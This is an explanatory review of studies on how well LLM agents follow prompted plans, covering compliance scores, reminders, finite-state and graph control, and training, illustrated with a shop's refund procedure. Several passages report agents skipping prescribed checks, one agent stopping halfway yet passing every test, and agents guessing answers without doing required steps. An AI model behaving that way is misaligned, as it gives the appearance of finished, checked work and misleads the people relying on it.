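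### When the plan leaves a phase out

Liu and colleagues found that an incomplete plan was worse than no plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote reproduction tests less consistently with a plan that left out only the reproduction phase than with no plan, which suggests that the plan weakened a useful habit without fully replacing it. A numbered list can look complete, so a model may assume that a missing step isn't needed.

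The researchers also say that both models kept reproducing faults when the plan didn't ask for it. The fidelity scores, which fall when an agent does things outside the plan, support this better for Devstral-small than for GPT-5 mini. With the three-phase plan, Devstral-small scored about 0.55, so its runs contained roughly 5.5 kinds of phase (3 ÷ 0.55), or 2.5 extra ones. With the plan that included reproduction and a summary, it had only about 1.2 extra kinds. The difference is about what one would expect if it kept reproducing faults in nearly every run. GPT-5 mini had about one extra kind of phase under both plans, and it often ran the project's existing tests anyway, which would account for the extra kind.

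Removing the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly because the model normally used tests to catch a wrong patch and improve it. Without that phase, it tended to submit too early. Removing validation hurt Devstral-small's performance less than removing the reproduction phase did. Liu and colleagues suspect that Devstral-small's training data included some of the faults and their fixes, and that the model could therefore write a correct patch without checking it.

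DeepSeek-R1's results are poor evidence about any of this. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 runs, typing them as ordinary text where the program expected a fixed format. The program returned errors and eventually ended the run. The same problem occurred in 413 runs when the plan included an added summary. An agent writes the summary only after it has finished the repair, so this addition is very unlikely to have distracted the model from fixing the fault. More likely, small changes to the prompt disrupted how this model worked with SWE-agent. The finding that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan therefore rests mainly on the other three models.

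### Extra phases and a different order

One version of the plan told agents to run the project's existing tests before anything else and again at the end. This is sensible practice, and GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did it without being told. DeepSeek-V3 didn't, and its success rate fell when it was given this plan. On average, it carried out fewer than 60% of the plan's six phases. Liu and colleagues think the long output of the first tests led it to work on fixing the test setup instead of the fault.

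The summary had little effect on the models other than DeepSeek-R1. Liu and colleagues conclude that extra phases are most harmful early in a run, when they can distract a model that isn't used to them. That is plausible, but the two additions also differ in length and frequency. Running the existing tests can produce pages of output, and the plan called for it twice, while the summary is short and comes once. Testing the same phase early in one version of the plan and late in another would show whether timing matters.

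The reordered plan told agents to patch the code before reproducing the fault. DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, as it tended to do anyway. Devstral-small kept reproducing the fault first. An agent that does all four phases in the standard order gets an order score of 0.75 when the plan swaps the middle two. Devstral-small averaged exactly that on the faults it fixed, so it must have ignored the new order in nearly all of these runs.

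The model's success still fell moderately, even though it mostly kept its usual way of working. Either the conflicting instruction disrupted its work in a way that the order of phases doesn't show, or the fall was partly chance.

### Why reminders help

Repeating the standard plan every five steps was the only change that helped every model. Liu and colleagues tested it because they suspected that the plan has less influence as the history grows. They report that the reminders stopped agents from getting sidetracked, for example by exploring unrelated folders.

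Some models comply less than others, and the main reason can't be that the plan's influence fades over a long run. Under the standard plan, Devstral-small had by far the longest runs, averaging 179 transitions between actions, and it followed the phases most closely. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 27 and DeepSeek-R1 21, yet both often skipped phases. An agent that leaves out the reproduction test in a run this short was probably never going to write one.

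Reminders also raised compliance only for DeepSeek-V3, although they raised success for all four models. This may be because the compliance score records whether each phase appears and when it first appears. An agent that goes through all four phases and then spends 50 steps off the plan still gets full marks for coverage and order. If reminders mainly shortened such detours, success would rise without much change in the score.

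It isn't clear that the content of the reminder mattered, because the researchers didn't try a general message, such as "keep working on the fault", at the same intervals. They also repeated only the complete plan. Repeating a plan with a missing phase might make the agent even less likely to carry out that phase.

The shop's agent would rarely need a reminder of a short procedure. In a long conversation, the program could repeat the refund plan every few tool calls, which would use some extra tokens. But the agent would still have to work out which branch it was on.

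### Does following the plan cause success?

Under the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied significantly better in runs that fixed the fault than in runs that failed (p = 0.00001 and p = 0.032). DeepSeek-V3 also complied slightly better in successful runs, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.60). GPT-5 mini complied slightly better in failed runs (p = 0.285).

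The difficulty of the faults explains GPT-5 mini's result. The model followed the plan more closely on hard faults and also failed more often on them, so comparing its solved and unsolved runs doesn't show how compliance affected success.

The table gives average plan compliance for solved and unsolved runs under four of the altered plans, scored against the altered plan each time.

| Plan | GPT-5 mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Devstral-small |
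|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reproduction | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.76 |
| No validation | 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.78 / 0.79 | 0.68 / 0.46 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Existing tests added | 0.79 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.68 | 0.65 / 0.34 | 0.91 / 0.89 |
| Summary added | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.92 / 0.89 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 has large gaps; for the other three models, the gap is never more than 0.04. Malformed tool calls probably caused most of DeepSeek-R1's gaps. A run that breaks off early covers few phases and fixes nothing, so it lowers both compliance and success without either affecting the other.

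Removing the plan is a better test, because the agents face the same faults with and without it. All four models did worse without a plan, so having one in the prompt helped, but this doesn't show that obeying it helped. DeepSeek-R1 complied least with the standard plan, yet its performance dropped the most without it. The DeepSeek models also did less work without a plan, so the plan may have helped partly by keeping them from stopping early.

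### How much of this is chance

Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times and, for each model, kept only the faults on which it always succeeded or always failed. That left 401 of the 500 for GPT-5 mini, 323 for DeepSeek-V3, 308 for Devstral-small and 287 for DeepSeek-R1, so between 20% and 43% of the results varied across runs of the same plan. Given this variation, DeepSeek-V3's gain of five faults under the reordered plan is far too small to mean anything, and its success rate on its consistent faults fell slightly, from 38.3% to 38%.

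Chance also makes it hard to interpret the faults that agents fixed only without a plan. GPT-5 mini fixed 34 of these, Devstral-small 28, DeepSeek-V3 23 and DeepSeek-R1 11. When the researchers counted only faults that the model had failed to fix in any of the three standard runs, the numbers fell to 4, 16, 4 and 7.

Some of those successes are probably still luck. A model with a 20% chance of fixing a fault will fail three times in a row about half the time, and may then succeed on the next attempt under any plan. The version of the plan without validation gives an idea of how often this happens. It produced 7, 19, 5 and 1 new successes on the same strict count, but the agents had validated their patches in those runs anyway, and Liu and colleagues accept that chance could explain them. Only DeepSeek-R1 had more new successes with no plan than with this version.

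The second benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, adds little. The models could fix hardly any of its 266 Python faults, so the researchers kept the 31 that at least one model had fixed under the standard plan. This favours the standard plan, because it excludes faults that agents could fix only with another plan. The average 13% fall in compliance is more informative. On these harder faults, agents often gave up on writing reproduction tests, and the DeepSeek models kept searching and patching without reaching validation.

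### Newer models and their defaults

The four models in this study date from 2025 or earlier. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly newer models on 256 rules for coding agents, such as checking the work after a change. The rules came up during 60 tasks, and the researchers scored each rule separately. To tell whether an agent was obeying a rule or would have done the same thing anyway, they also ran tasks without the rule and recorded what nine models did by default. Where they had no usable record, they relied on their own labels.

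All 12 models followed rules that went against the defaults less often than rules in general. The published gap of 3.6 to 7.4 points understates the difference between these rules and the rest, because the general score includes both. Rules that went against the defaults accounted for about 52% of all verdicts. The last column of the table gives each model's estimated score on the remaining rules, assuming that share is the same for every model.

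| Model | All rules | Rules against the default | Other rules (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 87% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% | 81% |

Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did about equally well on rules that conflicted with their default behavior. Opus scored higher overall because it did better on the other rules, which a model can satisfy by doing what it would have done anyway.

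A language model judged most of the results and agreed with people only 69% of the time, so the scores of individual models are rough. But the gap was even larger, at about 13 points, among the rules that a program could check. A more serious problem is that rules against the default may also be harder in other ways.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) avoided that problem by testing models with and without the same written instruction. Without it, Claude Opus 4.6 never did what the instruction required in 544 opportunities. With it in the project's configuration file, Opus complied 54.9% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 about 68%. A written instruction can therefore produce behaviour that a model doesn't show by default, but not reliably. The difficulty of overriding defaults could also help explain why Voria and colleagues found that agents in real projects followed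 some instructions consistently and others hardly ever, though they didn't compare the instructions with the agents' defaults.

Where a plan appears in the prompt may matter when it conflicts with something else there. In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues put contradictory rules in different places and recorded which rule each of nine older models followed. Rules in the system prompt, a project file or the user's message usually won against rules in a tool's description or a skill. The experiment used only four pairs of rules, so the ranking may not hold generally. Still, a shop that keeps its refund plan in a skill has reason to check that the system prompt doesn't contradict it.

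### Passing the tests and skipping the checks

More capable models can succeed without a plan and still skip steps when they have one. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), 16 developers planned two new features for a bookmark manager, using agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Each developer reviewed one plan in the agent's ordinary planning mode and one in Waypoint, a tool that displays assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria for the developer to edit. The agents then carried out all 32 plans on their own. For comparison, they also built the features 16 times without a plan.

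All 48 versions passed every test of the required behaviour, so the plan made no measurable difference to success on these two tasks, unlike in the older study. But the tests covered only the part of the program that handles data. One agent stopped halfway, without making the planned changes to the website and the mobile app, and still passed every test.

To see how well the agents followed the plans, the researchers traced 51 requests that developers had added during review. The agents carried out 42. Of the other nine, seven came from plans made in the ordinary mode, and six of those seven concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in stages. One developer had asked for a final comparison of the finished work with the original request, but the agent never did it, even though the accepted plan included it. The older models also tended to skip steps that check the work.

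Agents carried out 31 of 33 requests in the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 in the ordinary ones. With Waypoint, the agent is supposed to mark each criterion as complete and attach evidence, so it may be less likely to forget a final check. But the developers asked for different things in the two modes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. The Waypoint runs also took longer, averaging 21.7 minutes compared with 15.0.

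### When departing from the plan is good judgement

Liu and colleagues describe some departures from the plan that look sensible. Running a project's existing tests wasn't in the standard plan, but it can show whether a patch has broken something else. Skipping the reproduction test also makes sense if the fault is simple and the report gives its exact location.

In other cases, agents failed because they followed the plan. Some wrote a faulty reproduction test, then kept changing the patch to satisfy it and never succeeded. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the fault. The plan should have told the agent what to do if it couldn't write a working test. However, the model may have remembered the fix from its training data, and an agent that skips a test because it already knows the answer would be wrong to do the same on an unfamiliar fault.

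Other departures from the plan hurt the results. One agent started writing a reproduction test before looking at the code. It had to rewrite the test repeatedly, a later edit failed, and it never fixed the bug. Another submitted its patch without any testing, and the patch didn't work.

Liu and colleagues interpret Devstral-small's refusal to patch first as a preference for a more effective workflow. They may be right, but the runs look more like habit, because Devstral-small reproduced the fault first almost every time, and good judgement should depend on the case. GPT-5 mini's behaviour looks more like judgement, since it skipped the test on easy faults and wrote it more often on hard ones. But the success rates don't show whether it skipped the test on the right faults.

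Before relying on a plan, its writer can look for such habits by running the model on a few cases without it. If the model takes a step without being told to, seeing it take that step under the plan is weak evidence that it will follow the plan. The steps it skips or does in a different order need the most careful testing once the plan is in place.

How much freedom to allow depends on how much harm a wrong departure from the plan would do and who would notice it. A programmer can test a patch and throw it away if it's bad, but the shop can't easily take back a refund. The shop's agent also may not know why a step is there. Checking the delivery date catches false claims about when a package came, but the check can look pointless to an agent when the customer has just said that it came yesterday. The shop could let the agent choose how to word a question or when to ask for the order number,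 and require the date check in every case.

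## Letting a program keep track of the branches

When the whole plan is in the prompt, the model has to find its place, test the conditions and pick the next step each time the program calls it. Ordinary code can do much of this work instead by storing the current position, testing the conditions it has data for, and showing the model only the current step. Meyerson and colleagues' Tower of Hanoi system ran a linear task this way, with a vote on each move. In a branching plan, either code or the model must also choose the branch, depending on the design.

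### The refund plan as a program

The table shows how the shop could run its refund plan. Programmers call each position a state, and a program that moves between a fixed set of states by fixed rules is a finite-state machine.

| State | What the model is asked to do | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Ask for the order number | Runs `find_order` and stays here if no order matches |
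| Date | Nothing | Subtracts the delivery date from today's date and goes to Seal or Refusal |
| Seal | Ask about the package and report "sealed", "open" or "unclear" | Sets the refund to 100% or 80%, or asks again if the reply is unclear |
| Payment | Nothing | Runs `issue_refund` once |
| Receipt | Write a short email | Runs `send_email` and goes to Close |
| Refusal | Explain that the refund period is over | Goes to Close |
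| Close | Nothing | Runs `close_ticket` |

For the $45 order that arrived on 20 November, the program counts 15 days on 5 December and moves to Seal. The customer writes, "I opened it but never used it", and the model reports "open". The program multiplies $45 by 0.8 and refunds $36. The model can't skip the date check, lose its place or type the wrong amount, because the program handles all three. But the model can still misread the customer's message, and if it reports "sealed", the program will refund the full $45.

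Many designs fall between this one and a plan in a prompt. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) arranges them by how much control the stored state has over the agent. At the weak end, the state is a written checklist that the model reads and may override. StateFlow is a stronger design, in which a finite-state machine selects both the prompt and the tools the model may use.

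*LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that looping, branching and sequencing always belong in code, because a model samples its output from a probability distribution and so can never be guaranteed to choose the right next step, however capable it is. That is true, but a company also needs to know how often the model chooses wrongly in practice, and whether the program around it adds its own errors.

### One prompt or a new prompt at each step

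*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on customer service. (IVR, interactive voice response, is the technology behind automated phone menus.) The three procedures, for online shopping, loans and telecommunications, were each drawn as a graph. One agent had the entire procedure in a single prompt, written as if-then statements, along with all the tools. The other saw one node of the graph at a time, with only that node's tools. After each tool call, code tested a condition on the result, such as whether `riskLevel` equalled "acceptable", and replaced the prompt with the next node's.

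The researchers tested the agent in 703 conversations with a simulated customer. Everything worked in some, but in others a tool failed or the customer couldn't supply a required detail, and the agent was supposed to stop before any step that depended on that tool or detail.

Their coverage score for a conversation is 0 if the agent's sequence of tool calls differs from the expected one in any way. If the sequence matches, the score is the number of correct parameters divided by the number expected. Suppose a refund takes four calls with six parameters in total. An agent that skips the receipt call scores 0, while one that refunds $45 instead of $36 scores 5/6, or 0.83.

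The table gives average scores, with the single prompt first and the changing prompts second.

| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | A detail is missing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 / 0.873 | 0.511 / 0.857 | 0.309 / 0.530 | 0.564 / 0.717 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.720 / 0.718 | 0.326 / 0.816 | 0.263 / 0.414 | 0.437 / 0.649 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 / 0.504 | 0.285 / 0.776 | 0.240 / 0.453 | 0.253 / 0.578 |
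| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 / 0.311 | 0.264 / 0.345 | 0.256 / 0.332 | 0.252 / 0.330 |

GPT-4o's 0.717 is probably a misprint for about 0.753. In the other seven cases, the overall score equals the average of the three columns before it, and GPT-4o's published telecommunications score is the same as GPT-4o mini's.

With changing prompts, GPT-4o mini scored higher overall than the larger GPT-4o did with a single prompt (0.649 against 0.564). It still scored lower on ordinary cases (0.718 against 0.871). Its lead came from the disturbed conversations, in which agents with the single prompt often carried on after a failed call or without a required detail. For both GPT models, changing the prompts made no difference when everything worked. A single prompt that clearly says what to do after a failure might therefore provide some of the benefit more simply.

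The weaker models improved on ordinary cases too, especially Claude 3.5 Haiku. But all four models date from 2024. Balaji and colleagues also work for Observe.AI, which uses the changing-prompt design to handle more than 6,000 customer calls a day.

Code that picks the branch doesn't check the values the model enters into a tool. In one conversation, a customer gave a credit score of 720, and the agent entered 700, the example value in the tool's description. Agents of both designs made this kind of mistake, but those with changing prompts made it less often.

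### Keywords in a written plan

Drawing a graph takes some technical skill. Srivastava, Khojastepour and colleagues (2026), in *RunAgent*, let the author write numbered steps in ordinary language and add a few keywords that a program recognises:

- GOTO jumps to a numbered step.
- IF carries out an instruction only when a condition holds. The instruction can be a GOTO, which makes a branch or a loop.
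- FORALL repeats an instruction for every item in a list. The researchers added it because models often handled only some of the items.

Part of the refund plan might read "IF the order arrived more than 30 days ago, GOTO 8". The program finds the keyword and makes the jump, but a language model judges whether the condition is true. The plan's author can put the word PYTHON in front of a step to run it as generated code, which would suit subtracting dates.

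The researchers used GPT-4o throughout and had it generate a plan for each problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model solved the problem directly, when it had the plan in its prompt, and when RunAgent carried out the same plan.

| Task | No plan | Plan in the prompt | RunAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 58.3% | 46.9% | 81.1% |
| Planning trips | 3.1% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
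| Statistics problems | 72.2% | 70.8% | 80.6% |
| Calculus problems | 70.7% | 65.9% | 78.1% |
| Differential equations | 50.0% | 42.0% | 62.0% |

On four of the five tasks, GPT-4o did worse with a plan in its prompt than with no plan, but the same plan helped when a program enforced it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o reads a plan as a whole instead of working through it, so it neither benefits from the steps nor makes full use of its own reasoning.

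The keywords don't account for all of RunAgent's performance. RunAgent also writes and runs code, checks each result against a list of constraints, and retries steps that fail. Turning off the constraint checks lowered the scheduling score from 81.1% to 75.4%, but the researchers didn't test the other parts separately. When a step has failed too many times, a model produces an answer without further checks and the plan continues. A shop would have to change this so that a refund stops at that point and goes to a person.

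### When the model still picks the branch

Dennis and colleagues got the opposite result from Balaji and colleagues. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 both with the whole flowchart in its prompt and with LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents as graphs, which kept track of the current node and gave the model only that node's instructions.

| Procedure | Failures, whole flowchart in the prompt | Failures, LangGraph |
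|---|---|---|
| Travel booking | 11.5% | 24% |
| Technical support | 0.5% | 9% |
| Insurance claims | 5% | 17% |

The judge was also a Claude model, which might be biased toward Claude's freer style of writing. The researchers therefore had GPT-4.1 score the conversations again, on five criteria for each of the three procedures. Its scores favoured the whole flowchart in 11 of the 15 comparisons and LangGraph in none.

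The program in this experiment kept track of the position but didn't test the conditions. At each branch, an extra call to the model chose the next node. With this arrangement, the model can still misjudge the conditions, and it can't see the rest of the procedure. Some conversations looped between two nodes, and others jumped to an ending before the customer had what they needed. In the insurance procedure, misclassifying a claim at the start led to the wrong questions and then the wrong decision on coverage.

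The procedures also involved no tools, so there were no tool outputs for code to test. Dennis and colleagues accept that a program may be worthwhile when an agent works with databases or the model is weaker. Their result is good evidence against adding a graph to a purely conversational procedure for a strong model, but it has little bearing on code that compares two dates.

Schabert and Peters tested a simpler form of control on 13 of the Amazon benchmark's procedures. A server released one step at a time, and the agent had to report the result of each before seeing the next. The server didn't choose branches, so the agent had to handle any condition inside the step it was given.

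Giving agents one step at a time made them much less likely to guess. On business background checks, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers had come from runs that skipped most or all of the prescribed checks. That share fell to between 0% and 8%. When only correct answers from runs that used at least half of the expected tools were counted, the small model Ministral 3 8B's score rose from 61.0% to 67.5%. The three larger models' scores changed by less than 3 points, and only GLM 5's change, a drop, was significant.

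The models did clearly worse on two branching procedures, by an average of 22 and 14 points. Schabert and Peters attribute this to the agent's inability to look ahead. Delivering the procedures one step at a time also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) similarly warns that splitting a procedure into separate calls may not help if one of the steps still contains a complicated set of conditions. Hiding the rest of the plan from the model is therefore not worthwhile unless code also takes over some of the decisions.

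### Plans that agents declare themselves

Some agents write their own plan at the start of a task. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* measured how often agents follow these plans, using three open models and four sets of tasks. The agent chose a type of plan, wrote the plan, and then worked in an ordinary agent loop with the plan in its context. A run counted as keeping the plan's structure if the declared steps happened in the declared order, even if the agent took other actions in between.

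Only about 22% to 45% of runs did so on household tasks in a text simulation (ALFWorld), website tasks (Mind2Web) and software repairs (SWE-bench Verified), except for Gemma 4 on software repairs, at 12%. On a second set of website tasks, WebArena, 42% to 68% did. All these figures are rough. When two people labelled 100 of the household runs, their agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was only 0.35, and the automatic check agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other.

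Departing from a plan the agent wrote itself is different from disobeying one it was given. The agent wrote its plan before it had seen the results of any action, and nobody else needed those particular steps. If it planned to look for a mug in the cupboard and then saw one on the table, dropping the step was sensible. The shop's date check, by contrast, applies a rule that the agent didn't make and can't revise. Low adherence to declared plans therefore doesn't predict how often agents break given ones, though it does show how loosely a plan in the context controls what an agent does next.

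The researchers also built a separate executor for each type of plan. The table shows the success rates of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| How the agent worked | Household tasks | Software repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 0.440 | 0.384 |
| Own plan in the context | 0.480 | 0.360 |
| Executor for a fixed plan | 0.556 | 0.372 |
| Executor for the type the model chose | 0.721 | 0.415 |
| Best single executor | 0.918 | 0.442 |

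The headline gains, from 0.48 to 0.92 and from 0.36 to 0.44, compare the second row with the last. Each comes from using one executor for every task of that kind, chosen because it scored best. On household tasks, the best executor was a search that wrote several plans, tried each one and kept the most promising run. Extra attempts explain part of its lead, but it still beat three ordinary runs judged in the same way. On software repairs, the best executor split the task among workers and scored only 0.058 higher than using no plan.

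The third row is closest to the shop's situation because that executor carries out a fixed list of steps in order. It added 0.076 on household tasks and 0.012 on repairs. Most of the improvement therefore came from better methods rather than from making the agent do what it said it would. The most successful method, search, wouldn't work for live refunds.

### Customers who leave the script

Programs that control every step have trouble with people who don't follow the order. Shi and colleagues describe customers who change what they want, skip ahead or go back, or answer a question with something unrelated. In a strict graph, each detour needs its own arrows out of and back into every state where it might occur. Allowing these three kinds of detour from each of the refund program's seven states would take 21 arrows out and 21 back.

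The FlowAgent system lets the model choose the next action but gives each action preconditions. For example, the agent can't check for free appointments until it has checked the department. One set of controllers tells the model in advance which actions are unavailable. Another rejects a forbidden action after the model proposes it, and the model has to try again. If a patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the agent can't report a booking it never made.

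The table gives success rates for GPT-4o on three sets of conversations. The baseline is the best of three agents that had the procedure only in their prompts.

| Conversations | On script: prompt only | On script: FlowAgent | Off script: prompt only | Off script: FlowAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | 62.5% | 67.7% | 18.2% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 42.8% | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 32.8% | 4.0% | 7.2% |

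FlowAgent helped most when customers went off script, but its own success rate still fell by more than half on every set, which is not the slight decline the paper describes. The advice seems to have mattered at least as much as the rejections. In a separate test with off-script customers, removing the rejections lowered scores by less than 2 points on two of the three sets, and removing the advice as well lowered them by another 8 to 12. On the third set, the rejections made most of the difference.

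Shi and colleagues didn't test a strict graph, so their results don't show how much using one would reduce flexibility. The comparison also used models from 2024.

The refund program could use this idea and keep its states. In any state, the model could answer an unrelated question while the program waits. If the order number changes, the program would have to return to Order and erase the stored date, price and answer about the seal. Otherwise, it could check the new order against the old one's delivery date.

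### Conditions that code can't test

In *Beyond IVR*, code could test every condition because a tool returned a label for the situation, such as "acceptable" or "high" risk. The researchers had prepared these labels in advance. In a real bank, someone or something has to assess the risk first, and if that assessment is wrong, the code can take the wrong branch.

In *PADME*, a system from J.P. Morgan (Garg, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a model converts a written procedure into a graph, and each ordinary node gets a function to run. At decision nodes, which have no function, a model chooses the branch during the run based on everything known so far. Garg and colleagues argue that errors then build up mainly at the few decision points and in the parameters, rather than over every step.

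The same reasoning favours having code make decisions instead of the model where possible. A refund request for a recent order goes through three checks: whether the order exists, whether it arrived in the last 30 days, and whether the package is sealed. If a model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it gets all three right 94% of the time. If code handles the first two, the figure rises to 98%. *PADME* doesn't go this far. In its main example, a factory tests a part and sends it for maintenance if the result is negative. Code could probably read that result directly from the testing machine.

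Code can also handle a condition worse than a model does, even when the condition seems suited to code. For example, an order still in the post has no delivery date. A model might respond by telling the customer to wait, while a carelessly written program could crash or treat the missing date as a very old one. The programmer has to foresee such cases and write code to handle them.

### Errors in turning prose into a graph

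Most companies have their procedures in prose, so someone has to translate them into a graph. *COVENANT* (2026) does this automatically and shows that the final graph contains no forbidden path if the model's first reading of the text contained none. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover errors in that first reading, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026) measured such errors at Microsoft in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (a DAG is a directed acyclic graph). They used 635 artificial rules for directing customers' calls and messages, each with up to 15 branches. One rule raises a waiting customer's priority every 10 seconds and ends the conversation after three minutes, but only for customers in the United States.

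In the simple method, a model read one long prompt and wrote the complete workflow file. The staged method had three parts:

1. A model selected the actions, conditions and worked examples relevant to the rule.
2. A model wrote a short outline of the workflow from that selection.
3. An ordinary program expanded the outline into the full file.

The table shows how often all the conditions in a rule were exactly right.

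| Model | One prompt | Staged method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 56.5% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.1% | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.2% | 89.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.2% | 88.0% |

The staged method helped GPT-5.3-chat a great deal and the two strongest models very little. Models usually chose the right actions but lost details or conditions as the rules became denser. Iyer and colleagues conclude that the models understood the rules but had trouble writing out so much connected structure at once. The third stage helps by having a program do the repetitive part. If a rule applies to everyone except two groups, the model lists the groups once and the program writes out the conditions.

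Even the best result in the study, 91.0% for GPT-5.2 without the selection stage, leaves about one rule in eleven with a mistake. Nearly all the files from the staged method were valid, so the software would have accepted the wrong ones too. In *PrepBench* (2026), which had models translate code into data-processing workflows, most of the bad workflows didn't run. That is safer, because an immediate failure is a nuisance, while a workflow that runs with a missing condition can pay the wrong customers for months. A faulty graph also makes the same mistake in every case that reaches the fault, whereas a model that misreads a prompt may do so only some of the time.

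Other checks of generated graphs also found errors. *RegulAR* (2026) examined graphs of ten procedures, including recipes and science activities. All ten had a valid structure, but on average 5.2% of the actions and 3.3% of the links between them were wrong. Balaji and colleagues had a model invent ten customer-service graphs, and five contact-centre workers unanimously approved only four of them.

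A graph does let people inspect it before any customer is involved, and test every path if there are few enough. The shop would need test orders that arrived 29, 30 and 31 days ago, one that hasn't arrived, and one that doesn't exist, along with sealed, open and unclear replies. A record of each step also makes faults easier to find. In Schabert and Peters' pilot runs, the traces showed that agents were escalating complaints they had already resolved, because the procedure listed escalation first. Delivering one step at a time had lowered accuracy by 14 points, and swapping the order reduced that loss to 4.

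### Which conditions to give to code

Code should decide a condition if stored data or a tool's output contains every fact needed and the written rule allows only one answer for those facts. The model should decide it if that requires interpreting what a person wrote or judging a situation that the data doesn't describe. The model should then answer one narrow question by choosing from a fixed list of answers that includes "unclear", and code should act on the choice. Code should enforce limits that the agent must never break, even when the model makes the decision.

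| Condition in the refund plan | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Does the order exist? | Code |
| Has it arrived, and was that within the last 30 days? | Code |
| Has the customer opened the package? | The model, with "unclear" as an option |
| Is the customer asking about something else? | The model |
| Has the shop already refunded this order? | Code, immediately before any payment |

Some conditions need to be split between the model and code. If the shop gave full refunds for items that were "damaged on arrival and cost less than $50", the model would judge the customer's description of the damage and code would check the price. A condition can also move between the two. For example, if the refund form asks about the package, code can test the stored answer.

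## Training models to follow plans

Besides rewriting a plan or moving it into code, a company can train the model further (fine-tuning). It can teach the model to follow any plan it is given, or teach it one procedure so thoroughly that it no longer needs the plan. Training the model to follow plans in general keeps the plan in the prompt, where staff can edit it. Teaching it a single procedure can save the cost of sending the plan with every call, but the company may have to retrain the model when the procedure changes.

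### General examples or examples of the task

Zeng and colleagues tried both general training and training on the target task with the four small Qwen models from their comparison of linear and branching plans. For general training, they took 8,000 existing records of tool calls on everyday tasks, had GPT-4o write a plan to match each record, and kept 4,209 examples after filtering. For the target task, they had GPT-4o follow the company's plans on 537 requests, then trained the small models on the resulting 3,108 tool calls.

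The table shows Qwen3-14B's per-call accuracy on the company's tasks.

| Training | No plan | Branching plan | Linear plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 83.3% | 83.6% |
| 4,209 general examples | 33.2% | 88.2% | 92.7% |
| 537 examples of the target task | 90.2% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

General training made the model better at following plans but hardly changed its score without one. That makes sense, because the model couldn't learn the company's procedure from the general examples. Without a plan, general training lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 35.3% to 23.4% but raised the scores of the two Qwen2.5 models by 7.5 and 11.5 points. The researchers' statement that general training made models worse without a plan is therefore true only of Qwen3-8B.

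After training on the target task, Qwen3-14B did better without a plan than the untrained model did with one. Adding the plan still helped, raising the trained model's accuracy per call from 90.2% to 95.5%. By the same rough conversion as before, that raises the share of whole runs without errors from about 55% to about 77%. A company that has trained a model on its procedure therefore has good reason to keep the plan in the prompt.

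The scores after target training are probably too high. GPT-4o also produced the test's answers, so a model that had learned GPT-4o's mistakes got credit for repeating them. The researchers wrote separate request templates for each of the ten linear paths. If the shop wrote one set of invented messages for recent orders and another for late ones, a model could learn to tell them apart by their wording, without comparing the dates. Zeng and colleagues don't report checking for this.

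### Training plans without branches

General training helped more with linear plans than with branching ones in three of the four models. The table gives the branching score minus the linear score, in percentage points.

| Model | No training | General training | Target training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −6.6 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.1 | −4.8 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −6.5 | −2.6 |
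| Qwen3-14B | −0.3 | −4.5 | −2.5 |

No model got worse at branching plans. The gap between linear and branching plans grew for three models because they improved more on linear plans. Qwen2.5-7B was the exception, perhaps because it had been getting about half of all calls wrong and the training fixed a more basic weakness.

One of the published figures for Qwen3-8B is probably a misprint. The paper reports that after general training, 69.3% of the model's calls with a branching plan had a valid format. Multiplying this by its scores for tools (88.3%) and parameters (97.2%) gives an overall accuracy of 59.5%, but the paper reports 82.8%. Swapping the first two digits of the format score makes it 96.3% and the overall accuracy 82.7%, so the reported overall score and the gap in the table are probably right.

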